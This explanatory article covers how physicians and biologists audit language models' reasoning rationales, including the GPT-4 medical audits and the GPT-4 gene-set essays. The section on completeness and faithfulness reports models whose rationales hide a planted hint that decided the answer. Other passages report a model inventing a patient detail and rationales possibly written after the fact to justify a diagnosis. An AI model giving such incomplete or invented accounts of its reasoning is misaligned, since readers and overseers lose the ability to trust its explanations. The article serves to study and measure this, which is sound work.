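# Expert fact-checking of language models' chain-of-thought rationales in science

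## What experts check when they check a rationale

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to produce new text. When it answers a scientific question, it often writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or alongside the answer. The technique began as a way of prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave a model a few worked examples with the steps written out, and the model then wrote out steps for new problems. This raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. Developers now train models to reason this way without examples. A rationale is all the reasoning text a model writes for one question.

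A rationale looks like an explanation, and people use it as one. In an expert audit, physicians, biologists or chemists check each claim in a rationale against the evidence in their field. Their findings bear on how far people can trust a rationale when its answer is right.

### A right answer with a false claim beside it

Suppose someone asks a model whether a patient with blood type AB-positive can receive red cells from an O-negative donor. The right answer is yes. The model answers yes, and gives this rationale:

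> Type O red cells carry neither the A nor the B antigen. Rh-negative red cells lack the RhD antigen. People with type AB blood have antibodies against both A and B in their plasma. These antibodies cannot attack cells that lack both the A and B antigens. The transfusion is therefore compatible.

The sentence about AB plasma is false. People with type AB blood have neither anti-A nor anti-B antibodies, either of which would attack their own cells. The answer is still correct because type O cells have nothing for these antibodies to bind to, whether or not the patient has them.

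The error does no harm to someone who only wanted to know about this one transfusion, but a student who remembers it will conclude that an AB-positive patient cannot receive type A or type B red cells. In fact, such patients can receive red cells of every ABO type. The student will also think AB plasma is dangerous to other people, when hospitals value it because they can give it to patients of any ABO group. A false claim can therefore do harm even if it did not influence the answer, because readers remember it and apply it to other questions.

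Not everyone thinks the reasoning deserves this much attention. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which is useful although nobody can follow how it arrives at a structure. Researchers can perhaps ignore the reasoning if they can verify the result by other means. Mitchell also notes that a system that is right for the wrong reasons is hard to trust on problems where no such check exists. Much of medicine lacks such a check. A clinician with an unusual patient has no known correct answer to compare against, and the rationale may be the main thing she can examine.

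### Accuracy, validity, completeness and faithfulness

A rationale is factually accurate if its claims are true according to the field's evidence. The blood-type rationale contains one inaccurate claim.

A rationale is logically valid if each step follows from what came before. The blood-type rationale is valid because its conclusion follows from its other sentences. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish validity from groundedness, by which they mean agreement with the information in the question and any documents supplied with it. Groundedness is close to factual accuracy, but a grounded claim can be false if the model repeats an error from a supplied document.

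A rationale is complete if it leaves out nothing that matters. A haematologist might object that the example never mentions antibodies against other blood groups, such as Kell, for which laboratories also test, though this omission makes no sentence false. A stricter kind of completeness requires the rationale to include the evidence the model used. In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie tested six small open models by slipping the right answer into the prompt, disguised as a user's guess. For each model, they took 30 cases in which the guess had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the rationales never mentioned the guess, and 37% to 59% of those were still logically correct on inspection. The percentages are rough, because one author did all the labelling and the numbers per model are small, but they are enough to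 show that a rationale can pass a careful reading and still omit what decided the answer.

A rationale is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. The model in the example may have produced its "yes" from the familiar rule that O-negative donors can give red cells to anyone, in which case the sentences about antibodies played no part. A haematologist cannot tell this by reading the rationale. Researchers investigate it in other ways, such as altering claims to see whether the answer changes. Many papers, however, use "faithfulness" to mean something else. Lee and Hockenmaier found that its most common meaning is consistency between the generated text and the question or the earlier steps, which an attentive reader can check.

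A rationale can fail on truth or faithfulness without failing on both. If a model relied on a mistaken belief about AB plasma, a rationale containing that belief would be false but faithful, while one made up of textbook truths that had no bearing on the answer would be accurate but unfaithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two specialists in language-model reasoning label over a thousand rationales from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller open models. Among 790 right answers, 185 (23%) came with a rationale the specialists judged unfaithful, and among 393 wrong answers, 189 (48%) came with one they judged faithful. Nobody can observe a model's inner reasoning directly, so the specialists relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps, some of which are also faults of validity. *FaithCoT-Bench* is therefore weaker evidence about what went on inside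 the models than about how the texts read. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which measures unfaithfulness by calculation rather than from human labels, also finds no consistently clear link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers across datasets and models.

An expert who checks a rationale's claims against the literature measures factual accuracy, and often judges validity and completeness to some extent. This check does not establish faithfulness, which is whether the rationale reflects how the model reached its answer.

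### Which text reviewers can read

A reviewer may be checking the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, or an explanation that someone asked the model to include in its answer.

In late 2026 the leading commercial models do not show their full reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. By default these models return no reasoning text, though developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. The models may refuse a request that tries to draw their internal reasoning into the answer. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and supplies a summary only on request. Google, in documentation for Gemini 2.5 and the Gemini 3 series, describes its summaries as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts", and developers have to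 switch them on. Models that anyone can download and run are more open. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss model gives full access to its reasoning.

Experts who check only a summary of the reasoning may be unable to tell whether a false claim came from the model that reasoned or the model that summarised, and they may miss errors that the summary left out. If they check the full reasoning instead, they need a rule for claims that the model later withdraws, since it may abandon an approach that fails.

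A requested explanation avoids both problems and is the text an ordinary user reads. Its position still matters, because an explanation written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it. When Wei and colleagues had Google's LaMDA 137B write its reasoning before the answer, the model solved 14.3% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer and 6.5% with no reasoning.

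### The steps of an audit

Auditors start by choosing questions. They can estimate how often errors occur in a defined set, such as one year's licensing examination, if they sample it at random, but not if they pick questions for some special feature. Richards and colleagues looked only at cases where a planted hint had changed the answer, so they claim that misleading rationales exist but don't say how common they are in normal use. Auditors also have to decide whether to include questions the model got wrong, because without those, they cannot compare the reasoning behind right and wrong answers.

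Next they split each rationale into units. It is easiest to cut at sentences or blank lines, but Lee and Hockenmaier warn that the size of the steps then depends on writing habits the model picked up in training. Some researchers have a language model split the text instead. A step can also hold several claims. "Type O red cells carry neither the A antigen nor the B antigen" is one sentence but, on a strict count, two claims. Reviewers need instructions for marking such a sentence when one claim is true and the other is false. Audits that split the same text differently can report different percentages.

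Researchers must also decide what reviewers may see. A physician who knows that the answer was right may judge the reasoning more leniently, and one who knows that a famous model wrote it may be more lenient or stricter. Blinded review hides such facts, but a reviewer without the official answer may have to work out a hard question alone and may get it wrong.

To check the claims in a rationale, some audits rely on what the experts already know, which is quick and works for textbook facts. Others require experts to search the literature, which is slow but catches false claims that sound right to a specialist. The date of the evidence matters in fields where guidelines change, because a claim that is true under one year's guideline can be false under the next year's.

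After that, the reviewers label each claim. "True" and "false" are seldom enough, because published research may not address a claim or may be divided on it. A third label, such as "uncertain", means reviewers don't have to guess. The auditors must then say how they count uncertain claims. If 16 of 20 claims are true, 2 are false and 2 are uncertain, claim accuracy is 80% when uncertain claims count as failures, 89% when they are left out and 90% when they count as true.

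Some graders score the rationale as a whole instead of checking each claim. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has a rubric that rates factuality from 1 to 5, where 4 means "mostly accurate with minor factual errors". Readers can't tell from this score how many claims were false, or which ones.

### Turning labels into a result

The last step is to combine the labels, and the choice of summary can change how accurate the rationales appear. Suppose one rationale has 9 correct claims out of 10 and another has 2 out of 4. Pooling all the claims gives an accuracy of about 79%, while averaging the two rationales' scores gives 70%.

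| Summary measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy per rationale | (90% + 50%) / 2 | 70% |
| Pooled claim accuracy | (9 + 2) / (10 + 4) | 79% |
| Error-free rationales | 0 of 2 | 0% |

The mean gives every rationale the same weight, so a short, inaccurate one pulls it down as much as a long one would. Long rationales dominate the pooled figure because they contain more claims. Both measures are legitimate, but a reader who wants to know how likely a given rationale is to contain no false claims needs the error-free share.

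The share of error-free rationales falls quickly with length. If each claim has probability *p* of being correct and errors are independent, a rationale of *n* claims is error-free with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% accuracy per claim, 77% of five-claim rationales are error-free, but only 36% of 20-claim rationales are. For 90% of 20-claim rationales to be error-free, accuracy per claim would have to be about 99.5%. Real errors tend to cluster, since one misunderstanding can spoil several sentences in a row, so more rationales are error-free than the formula predicts.

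Figures that count affected texts need the same caution in reverse. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes an April 2026 study in which researchers annotated every step that AI agents (language models connected to tools) took in 619 scientific reasoning tasks. The agents made claims without supporting evidence in 53% of the tasks. This figure is a share of tasks, so the share of all claims that were unsupported could be much lower, and an unsupported claim may also be true.

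When two reviewers label the same claims, auditors usually report how well they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who call nearly everything true will agree most of the time without reading closely. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of claims on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two reviewers label 100 claims. Both say "true" for 70 and both say "false" for 10. They disagree on the other 20, and each calls 10 of those true. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each reviewer said "true" 80 times and "false" 20 times, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. When false claims are rare,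 kappa can be low even though the reviewers seldom differ.

Agreement scores also depend on when the auditors calculate them. Shen and colleagues report values from 0.81 to 0.97, but these are for the final labels, after the two specialists had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. Agreement would probably be lower between two reviewers who labeled the same material without speaking to each other.

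### Right and wrong answers, sound and flawed rationales

Judging both the answer and the rationale places each question in one of four groups, according to whether the answer is correct and whether the rationale is sound. "Sound" here means that the reviewer found no false claim in the rationale. This is looser than the standard in logic, where a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion, so a rationale can count as sound here even if the answer is wrong.

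| | Sound rationale | Flawed rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Every claim about the blood types is true, and the model answers yes. | The model wrongly gives AB patients antibodies against A and B, and still answers yes. |
| **Wrong answer** | Every claim is true, but the model omits a needed fact or slips at the end, and answers no. | The model claims that AB patients have antibodies against type O cells, and answers no. |

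Auditors compare the two rows to learn whether a correct answer indicates sound reasoning. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers had sound rationales, a right answer would be evidence of a sound rationale, though far from a guarantee. If the two shares were equal, knowing whether an answer was right would not help predict whether its rationale was sound.

Wei and colleagues made an early version of this comparison when they read 50 right and 50 wrong answers from LaMDA 137B on GSM8K by hand. They found almost no bad reasoning in the rationales for right answers. In the main text they report two rationales that reached the answer by coincidence, but in the appendix they report one. In the appendix's example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model worked out that each group had 12 penguins, never subtracted them from the total, and gave 12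 as the number left, which happens to be correct. Of the rationales for wrong answers, 46% had only a minor mistake, such as a slip in calculation, and 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence.

So a right answer was good evidence of right reasoning for simple arithmetic in 2022, but this does not hold for harder problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 collection of mathematical solutions with errors marked step by step, where 51.8% of the correct answers to olympiad-level problems came from flawed reasoning.

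It also does not carry over to other kinds of question, for a reason Wei and colleagues recognized. A model that must produce a number from scratch will rarely hit the right one by luck, but a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and half the time on a yes-or-no question like the one about blood types. Many examinations in science and medicine use these formats and also depend on facts about the world, so a reviewer cannot settle a doubtful step by redoing a sum. Wei and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their check and asked for future work on whether the claims in such rationales are true.

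## Physicians reviewing GPT-4's medical rationales

In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) gave questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Hother, who worked in clinical immunology at Copenhagen University Hospital, then read 50 of the model's rationales, a check similar to the one Wei and colleagues published that year for arithmetic.

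Hother assessed each rationale for reasoning, recall of medical knowledge, and comprehension of the question. For each skill, he recorded whether the rationale contained at least one success and whether it contained at least one failure, so a rationale could receive both marks. He did not count claims. InstructGPT had answered 16 of the 50 questions correctly.

| Failure found at least once | Rationales for 16 right answers | Rationales for 34 wrong answers |
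|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reasoning step | 2 | 29 |
| Incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 4 | 25 |
| Misreading of the question | 1 | 17 |

Some rationales had more than one fault, so between 4 and 7 of the 16 right answers came with a faulty rationale, compared with at least 29 of the 34 wrong answers. "Insufficient knowledge" also covers things the model left out, so not all of these faults were false claims.

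Of the 34 rationales for wrong answers, 20 contained at least one correct reasoning step and 22 recalled some medical knowledge correctly. In 47% of the 34, InstructGPT did not narrow the options down to one, and it chose a final letter only after a second prompt for an answer.

One of the published examples concerns a nine-year-old boy with leukemia whose cancer cells carry an exchange of material between chromosomes 9 and 22. The question is which of four facts about him most strongly indicates a poor prognosis, and the right answer is the chromosome finding. With one prompt, InstructGPT chose that answer but contradicted itself in its reasoning. It wrote that children generally do better than adults with leukemia, and then that all the factors it had listed, including the boy's age, indicated a poor prognosis. When prompted to think "like a medical expert", the same model wrote that children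 under ten relapse much more often, and chose age.

One annotator and 16 right answers were enough to detect a large difference but not to measure it precisely. InstructGPT also scored only about 46% on the full test set, while a person needs about 60% to pass. In a later revision of their paper, Liévin and colleagues quote a score of 86.1% for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When a model answers most questions correctly, most of the rationales people read accompany right answers.

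### Reviewing a rationale without seeing the case

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), at Stanford University and the Palo Alto veterans' hospital, studied GPT-4's diagnoses in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*. They removed the answer options from USMLE questions that ask for a diagnosis, so GPT-4 had to name the disease itself and could not get it right by guessing among the options.

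The researchers tried several prompts, each with two worked examples that imitated a way physicians think. One prompt asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. In one of its examples, an 80-year-old woman becomes short of breath after hip surgery. The sample rationale lists six possible causes, then gives fat embolism (fat droplets blocking blood vessels) as the diagnosis because she has petechiae, small spots of bleeding in the skin. With this prompt, GPT-4 diagnosed 78% of 498 cases correctly, compared with 76% when the prompt asked only for step-by-step deduction.

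Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2023) argued in a preprint of the same title that such rationales would help physicians decide when to trust a model, but they reported no check of the rationales. They left to future work whether the rationales were "sufficiently logical, accurate and devoid of hallucinations", though the journal version added a check.

Two internists reviewed the first 100 rationales that GPT-4 wrote with the differential diagnosis prompt. They were not shown the question, the official answer, or whether GPT-4's diagnosis had been graded correct. The team withheld the question to imitate the situation of a physician reading a model's assessment of a patient she has not examined. The reviewers counted every inaccuracy and instance of false logic they found.

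The physicians found false statements in 65% of GPT-4's rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers. Rationales averaged 0.82 inaccuracies for wrong answers and 0.11 for right ones.

The two figures for right answers are inconsistent. If 18% of the rationales had at least one error, the average number of errors per rationale must be at least 0.18. Either one of the figures is mistaken or they count different things, perhaps false logic and inaccuracies. The figures for wrong answers, 65% and 0.82, are consistent. The difference between right and wrong answers is large on either measure, but its exact size is uncertain.

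The small sample adds to that uncertainty. If about 22 of the 100 diagnoses were wrong, the 65% is about 14 rationales, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 80%. Savage and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.98 for physicians' agreement when grading GPT-4's answers, but they give no such figure for the rationales. The 0.98 is little evidence of how well physicians agreed on the rationales, because deciding whether a diagnosis matches the official one is much easier than deciding whether an argument contains a mistake.

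### What a reader can infer from a flagged error

When a physician finds a false statement in one of these rationales, the probability that the diagnosis is wrong depends on how often the model is wrong overall. GPT-4 answered 22% of the full test set incorrectly with the differential diagnosis prompt, which can serve as an illustrative base rate. The share of wrong answers among the 100 reviewed rationales may have been somewhat different.

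Out of 1,000 answers, 220 would then be wrong and 780 right. Reviewers would flag an error in 65% of the wrong ones, which is 143, and in 18% of the right ones, which is about 140. A flagged rationale is therefore about equally likely to come with a wrong or a right answer:

P(wrong | flagged) = (0.22 × 0.65) / (0.22 × 0.65 + 0.78 × 0.18) ≈ 50%

Reviewers would find nothing wrong with the other 717 rationales, but 77 of these would still have a wrong answer:

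P(wrong | clean) = (0.22 × 0.35) / (0.22 × 0.35 + 0.78 × 0.82) ≈ 11%

So a flag more than doubles the chance that the answer is wrong, and a clean review halves it. This helps a physician decide which diagnoses to examine more closely, but it isn't enough to justify accepting or rejecting one, since half the flagged diagnoses are right and about one in nine of the clean ones is wrong.

An average of 0.11 errors per rationale among right answers means that at most 11% of those rationales could have been flagged. If the true share was 11%, a flag would raise the chance of a wrong answer to just over 62% instead of 50%. The chance after a clean review would hardly change, at 10%.

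The starting rate makes a bigger difference. On a set of difficult case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), GPT-4 got 34% right with the same kind of prompt. In a 2026 study reported by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, every language model tested reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. The next table applies the 65% and 18% to these rates.

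| Wrong answers before review | Chance of a wrong answer after a flag | Chance of a wrong answer after a clean review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 5% |
| 22% | 50% | 11% |
| 66% | 88% | 45% |

Only the middle row is close to what Savage and colleagues measured. Reviewers might find errors at different rates in harder cases or in the writing of newer models. But if the review still works about equally well, a larger share of the flagged rationales will belong to right answers as models improve. With a model that is right 90% of the time, a physician who rejected every diagnosis with a false statement in its rationale would reject more than two right diagnoses for each wrong one.

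The same news report gives a reason to keep reading such models' rationales anyway. The models usually reached the right final diagnosis but did consistently poorly at earlier steps, including listing the possible diagnoses. Physicians rely on that list to decide which tests to order.

### Errors that a reviewer cannot see without the case

The two internists found nothing false in the rationales for about a third of GPT-4's wrong answers. An example from the preprint shows how this can happen. A 30-year-old woman with asthma develops a cough and fever after a hiking trip in Mississippi, and a sample from her lungs contains a fungus. The correct diagnosis is histoplasmosis, an infection common in the Mississippi River Valley. GPT-3.5, an older model also tested, correctly repeated her symptoms and test results but left out the trip, and concluded that she probably had valley fever, a fungal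 infection of the dry American Southwest. A physician who had only this text would find no false statement before the diagnosis and could not know that the model had omitted the trip to Mississippi.

GPT-4 diagnosed the same patient correctly, but one of its rationales contains an invented fact. Prompted to start from a probability and update it with each piece of evidence, it wrote that the woman had not improved with her albuterol inhaler and therefore raised the probability of histoplasmosis from 25% to 30%. The case mentions the inhaler only as her asthma treatment, not whether it helped with the cough. A reviewer without the case would have no reason to doubt the claim, which is medically sensible and supports the right answer.

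The internists did not review either of these rationales, because the 100 they reviewed all came from GPT-4 with the differential diagnosis prompt. But a differential diagnosis can misstate or omit a patient's history just as easily. The 18% therefore probably underestimates the share of rationales for right answers that contained any kind of error.

A flag can help predict a wrong answer whether or not the rationale is faithful. Savage and colleagues expected prompts modelled on physicians' thinking to make GPT-4 more accurate, but the prompts did not. One possible explanation they give is that GPT-4 may have reached its diagnosis some other way and then justified it in the format the prompt asked for. If so, the error in a flagged rationale did not cause the wrong diagnosis, but it could still be a warning sign, because a wrong diagnosis is harder to defend with true statements than a right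 one.

### Reviewing with the official answer in hand

In the second audit of 2024, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 questions from the NEJM Image Challenge. In this quiz, readers look at a clinical image, such as a photograph of a rash or a CT scan, and choose among five answers.

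GPT-4V was prompted to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason to an answer, each under its own heading. Nine physicians each reviewed the responses in one of nine specialties. They first answered the questions in their specialty themselves, once from memory and once with outside sources. Then they read GPT-4V's response beside the official answer and explanation, and labelled each of the response's three parts "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect". They had to give a reason for either of the last two labels.

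GPT-4V chose the right answer to 169 of the 207 questions (81.6%). In 35.5% of those cases, the physician found a flaw in at least one part of the rationale.

| Part of the rationale | Flawed, as a share of right answers | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Image comprehension | 27.2% | 46 |
| Recall of medical knowledge | 8.9% | 15 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% | 21 |
| At least one part | 35.5% | 60 |

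The three parts add up to 82 flaws in 60 cases, so at least 11 cases had flaws in more than one part. Most of the flaws were in the descriptions of images. In one question, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis, a severe form of the disease, but did not recognise that two skin lesions shown from different angles came from the same illness. Its recall of medical facts was the most reliable, which fits its high score on written examinations.

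A "flaw" here could be an omission as well as a false claim. A description had to identify every key visual element to be labeled "correct", and "partially correct" covered minor omissions as well as minor inaccuracies. One of the published examples of a flaw behind a correct answer is only an omission. GPT-4V correctly named the eye condition but gave no sound reason to exclude Argyll Robertson pupil, in which the pupils also respond to near objects but not to light. If the reviewers caught most of the false claims, the share of correct answers with at least one false claim was therefore probably below 35.5%.

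The result also changed as the study grew. Jin's conference poster on an earlier, smaller version, *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, reported 88.0% right answers, with flawed rationales in 27.3% of them. These percentages fit a set of 100 questions with 88 right answers, 24 of which had flawed rationales. The published study tested its first 100 images in October 2023 and the other 107 in March 2024. If the poster covered the first batch and its labels did not change, GPT-4V got 81 of the later 107 questions right, and 36 of those 81 (44%) had flawed rationales. The later questions may have been harder, OpenAI may have changed the model in between, or the physicians may have become stricter.

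Jin and colleagues compared GPT-4V's answers with those of physicians, who got 77.8% right from memory and 95.2% with outside sources. Neither they nor Savage and colleagues compared rationales, though Jin and colleagues plan to, so these two audits don't show whether physicians' written reasoning would contain fewer errors than the models'. The American Hospital Association's *Clinicians and Chatbots* describes a Boston hospital study that did compare written reasoning, on 20 clinical cases. On a standard scale for clinical reasoning, GPT-4 had a median score of 10 out of 10, compared with 9 for attending physicians and 8 for residents. Despite its higher score, GPT-4 gave answers with plainly incorrect reasoning significantly more often than the residents did.

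### Nine physicians in nine specialties

For most of the 207 questions, the label depends on one physician's judgement. To see how much this matters, Jin and colleagues had a second reviewer assess the 34 internal medicine cases. Cohen's kappa between the two reviewers was 0.470 for image comprehension, 0.562 for recall of knowledge and 0.698 for reasoning. Agreement was lowest on image comprehension, where the audit found most of the flaws. Both reviewers could see the official explanation, so they were not simply disagreeing about the right diagnosis. They may have differed over which visual details were "key", or over how large an omission must be to matter. Later audits give more direct evidence of how often expert reviewers err.

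The researchers also ranked the nine physicians by how well they had answered the questions and by how many hidden flaws they found. The two rankings were almost the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.917, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. All but one of the physicians found hidden flaws.

Jin and colleagues suggest that reviewers who are better at answering the questions might also be better at finding flaws. This is plausible. If weaker reviewers missed flaws that a stronger colleague would have caught, then the 35.5% is too low, even though every reviewer had the official answer.

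The correlation cannot establish this, however, because each of the nine physicians reviewed a different specialty. If the dermatologist finds more flaws than the cardiologist, the difference may come from the reviewer or from the specialty. Perhaps most skin questions are easy for a dermatologist, while GPT-4V is bad at describing skin. The dermatologist would then score well and also find many flaws, without being a better reviewer than the others. Diligence could produce the same pattern, since a physician who spent more time on the questions probably also did so on the rationales.

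A correlation this strong among nine people is unlikely to be pure chance, but adding more specialties with one physician each would not reveal its cause. That would require several physicians from the same specialty to review the same rationales. If those who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws, differences between specialties could not explain the correlation. Only the 34 internal medicine cases had a second reviewer, and two physicians are far too few to test this. The figures for neurology and cardiology are also imprecise because each specialty had only 13 cases.

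### What blinding gains and loses

Savage and colleagues found flaws in 18% of the rationales for right answers, while Jin and colleagues found them in 35.5%. The audits used different models, questions and definitions of a flaw, but part of the gap probably comes from what the reviewers could see. Of the 60 flawed rationales in Jin's audit, 46 had a flaw in the description of the image, and a reviewer can't detect most such flaws without seeing the image. If Jin's audit had counted only flaws in knowledge and reasoning, it would have found them in between 21 and 36 of the 169 rationales for right answers, or 12% to 21%. The 18% that Savage and colleagues found falls within that range. This may be a coincidence, but the comparison shows how much a reviewer can miss without the original case.

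Savage and colleagues made the comparison between right and wrong answers fairer by hiding the answer from the reviewers. A physician who knows that a diagnosis is wrong will probably keep looking until she finds the mistake, which would make errors appear to cluster in the rationales for wrong answers. The gap between 65% and 18% is more convincing because the Stanford reviewers did not have the grades.

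The reviewers' blinding was imperfect. Each rationale ended in a diagnosis, and an experienced internist can often tell whether a diagnosis fits the findings listed above it. Both reviewers were also among the four physicians who graded GPT-4's answers for the main study, so they may have remembered some of the cases.

In Jin's audit, comparing the rationales for right and wrong answers would have been partly circular, because the guidelines describe "incorrect" reasoning as flawed reasoning that leads to an incorrect conclusion. A wrong answer therefore already meets part of the description. The 35.5% figure avoids this problem because it covers only right answers, though the physicians may have been lenient with those, for instance when GPT-4V described an image vaguely but still answered correctly.

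Having the official answer protected the review from the physicians' mistakes. Without looking anything up, they got 46 of the 207 questions wrong, and GPT-4V got 36 of those 46 right. On those 36, a physician without the official answer could easily have marked GPT-4V's reasoning as false because it contradicted her mistaken diagnosis. Letting the physicians consult outside sources would have removed most of this risk, since they missed only 10 questions when they could look things up, but that takes more time. The Stanford reviewers had no official explanation to correct them, so some of their flags may have been wrong, and it is hard to guess how many without a figure for how often they agreed.

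Reviewers could read the full case and the rationale, label the errors, and only then see the official answer and revise their labels. Keeping both sets of labels would give the auditors one set free of hindsight and another informed by the official explanation. With the case in front of them, reviewers would also catch an invented detail like the inhaler that had not helped. They would still rely on their own knowledge for any medical claim that the official explanation does not cover. Neither 2024 audit required reviewers to find published evidence for each claim, as biologists later did for essays about genes.

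## Biologists checking gene-function essays sentence by sentence

Genetics experiments often produce a list of genes. A lab might treat cells with a drug and find 40 genes that become more active. Genes that respond together often take part in the same process, so biologists try to work out what the listed genes do together, a task called gene set analysis. They usually compare the list with a database such as the Gene Ontology, whose curators record which genes take part in each of thousands of processes. If 20 of the 40 genes appear under "DNA repair", the drug probably affects DNA repair.

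Comparing a gene list with database entries helps least with the most interesting lists. A close match points to a process biologists already know. If nothing matches, they have to read about the genes one by one and work out what they might have in common. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) gave this task to GPT-4 and checked its reasoning against the literature.

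### Naming a gene set and defending the name

The prompt required GPT-4 to analyse the biological processes performed by a list of proteins before naming the most prominent one, so the essay came before the answer, as in chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 also had to rate its confidence in the name from 0 to 1, taking into account how many of the genes took part in the process. If it found no common process, it had to answer "System of unrelated proteins" with a confidence of 0.

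Hu and colleagues ran a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on 300 gene sets from experiments. Of these, 126 came from cells treated with drugs, 48 from viral infections, and 126 from groups of interacting proteins in cancer. GPT-4 named 135 of the sets and left the other 165 unnamed.

In a preprint of the study, Hu and colleagues reproduce an essay about 13 interacting proteins. GPT-4 named their shared function "Endosomal Sorting and Trafficking", with a confidence of 0.85. (Endosomes are compartments where a cell sorts material it has taken in.) Most of the nine numbered paragraphs describe one protein or one family of proteins, and a summary then argues for the name. GPT-4 wrote that two of the proteins, renin and SNRPA1, had no direct connection with endosomes, and gave this as a reason for its slightly lower confidence. The best match in the Gene Ontology shared only one gene with the list.

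### Four reviewers and 403 sentences

Four of the authors reviewed the essays for 20 of the gene sets, a total of 403 sentences. Hu and colleagues call these sets "selected" but give no selection rule, so the result may not hold for the other essays. In their methods section, they write that each reviewer recorded the number of unverified statements in each essay, but they don't explain how the four sets of counts became one verdict per sentence or report how often the reviewers agreed. Three of the reviewers, Mengzhou Hu, Rudolf Pillich and Dexter Pratt, had helped design the study.

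Reviewers first looked up simple statements in NCBI Gene, a US government database with an entry for each gene. The entries for oxytocin and its receptor, for example, confirm that the hormone binds to the receptor. For other statements, the reviewers searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for pairs of terms such as "TP53 cell cycle", or looked for review articles on a whole family of proteins. If they found no support within about ten minutes, they marked the statement as unverified.

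A sentence passed only if the reviewer found evidence for every fact in it. Of the 403 sentences, 354 passed (88%, or roughly 84% to 91% if the sentences were a random sample). Among the 49 that failed, 15 put a gene in the wrong functional category and 34 speculated about what a gene does.

### Unverified sentences and false ones

One of the 15 miscategorised genes was WDTC1. GPT-4 wrote that it "is involved in the regulation of the cell cycle and apoptosis" (programmed cell death). Researchers have instead described WDTC1 as part of an E3 ubiquitin ligase, a type of enzyme that tags other proteins, often for destruction, and linked it to obesity and fat-cell formation. These findings are a good reason to distrust GPT-4's sentence, but they don't disprove it, because many genes have several roles.

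The speculative statements are even harder to call false. GPT-4 wrote that the hormone system around renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure, "may be affected by vesicular trafficking processes". The reviewers could not confirm this. In the first version of the study, published under the same title, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2023) report another unverified claim, that the protein CDK5RAP1 interacts with TRMT61B. They call it plausible because both proteins modify transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to build proteins. GPT-4 may have made the interaction up, or the interaction may be real but unpublished. A reviewer who finds nothing in a ten-minute search cannot tell which is the case, especially for little-studied genes, where biologists most need help.

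The first version also quotes a plain error by GPT-4, which wrote that MMUT "catalyzes the conversion of homocysteine to methionine". A different enzyme catalyzes that reaction. Hu and colleagues reply that MMUT breaks down methionine to succinyl-CoA. Their correction is also imprecise, because MMUT performs only the last step of that pathway, and a strict reviewer might have failed it as well.

The 88% is therefore the share of sentences for which reviewers found full support, and far fewer than 12% may be false. Leaving out the 34 speculative sentences raises the pass rate to 96%, as does counting them as true. Later audits of explanations about gene regulation let reviewers label such sentences "uncertain". The 88% could also overstate accuracy, since reviewers looked for supporting evidence and did not have to search for papers that contradicted the sentences.

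Speculation can still mislead a reader. In an essay on why certain genes belong together, a string of "may be" statements can make a weak group look coherent. When Hu and colleagues counted the genes supporting each name, they included only those about which GPT-4 had made a definite assertion.

### Why long sentences fail more often

The sentence about renin shows how strict the all-facts rule is. GPT-4 correctly wrote that renin converts the protein angiotensinogen to angiotensin I and is a key component of the renin-angiotensin system, but the sentence failed because of the speculation in its last few words. If GPT-4 had put the speculation in a separate sentence, the rest could have passed.

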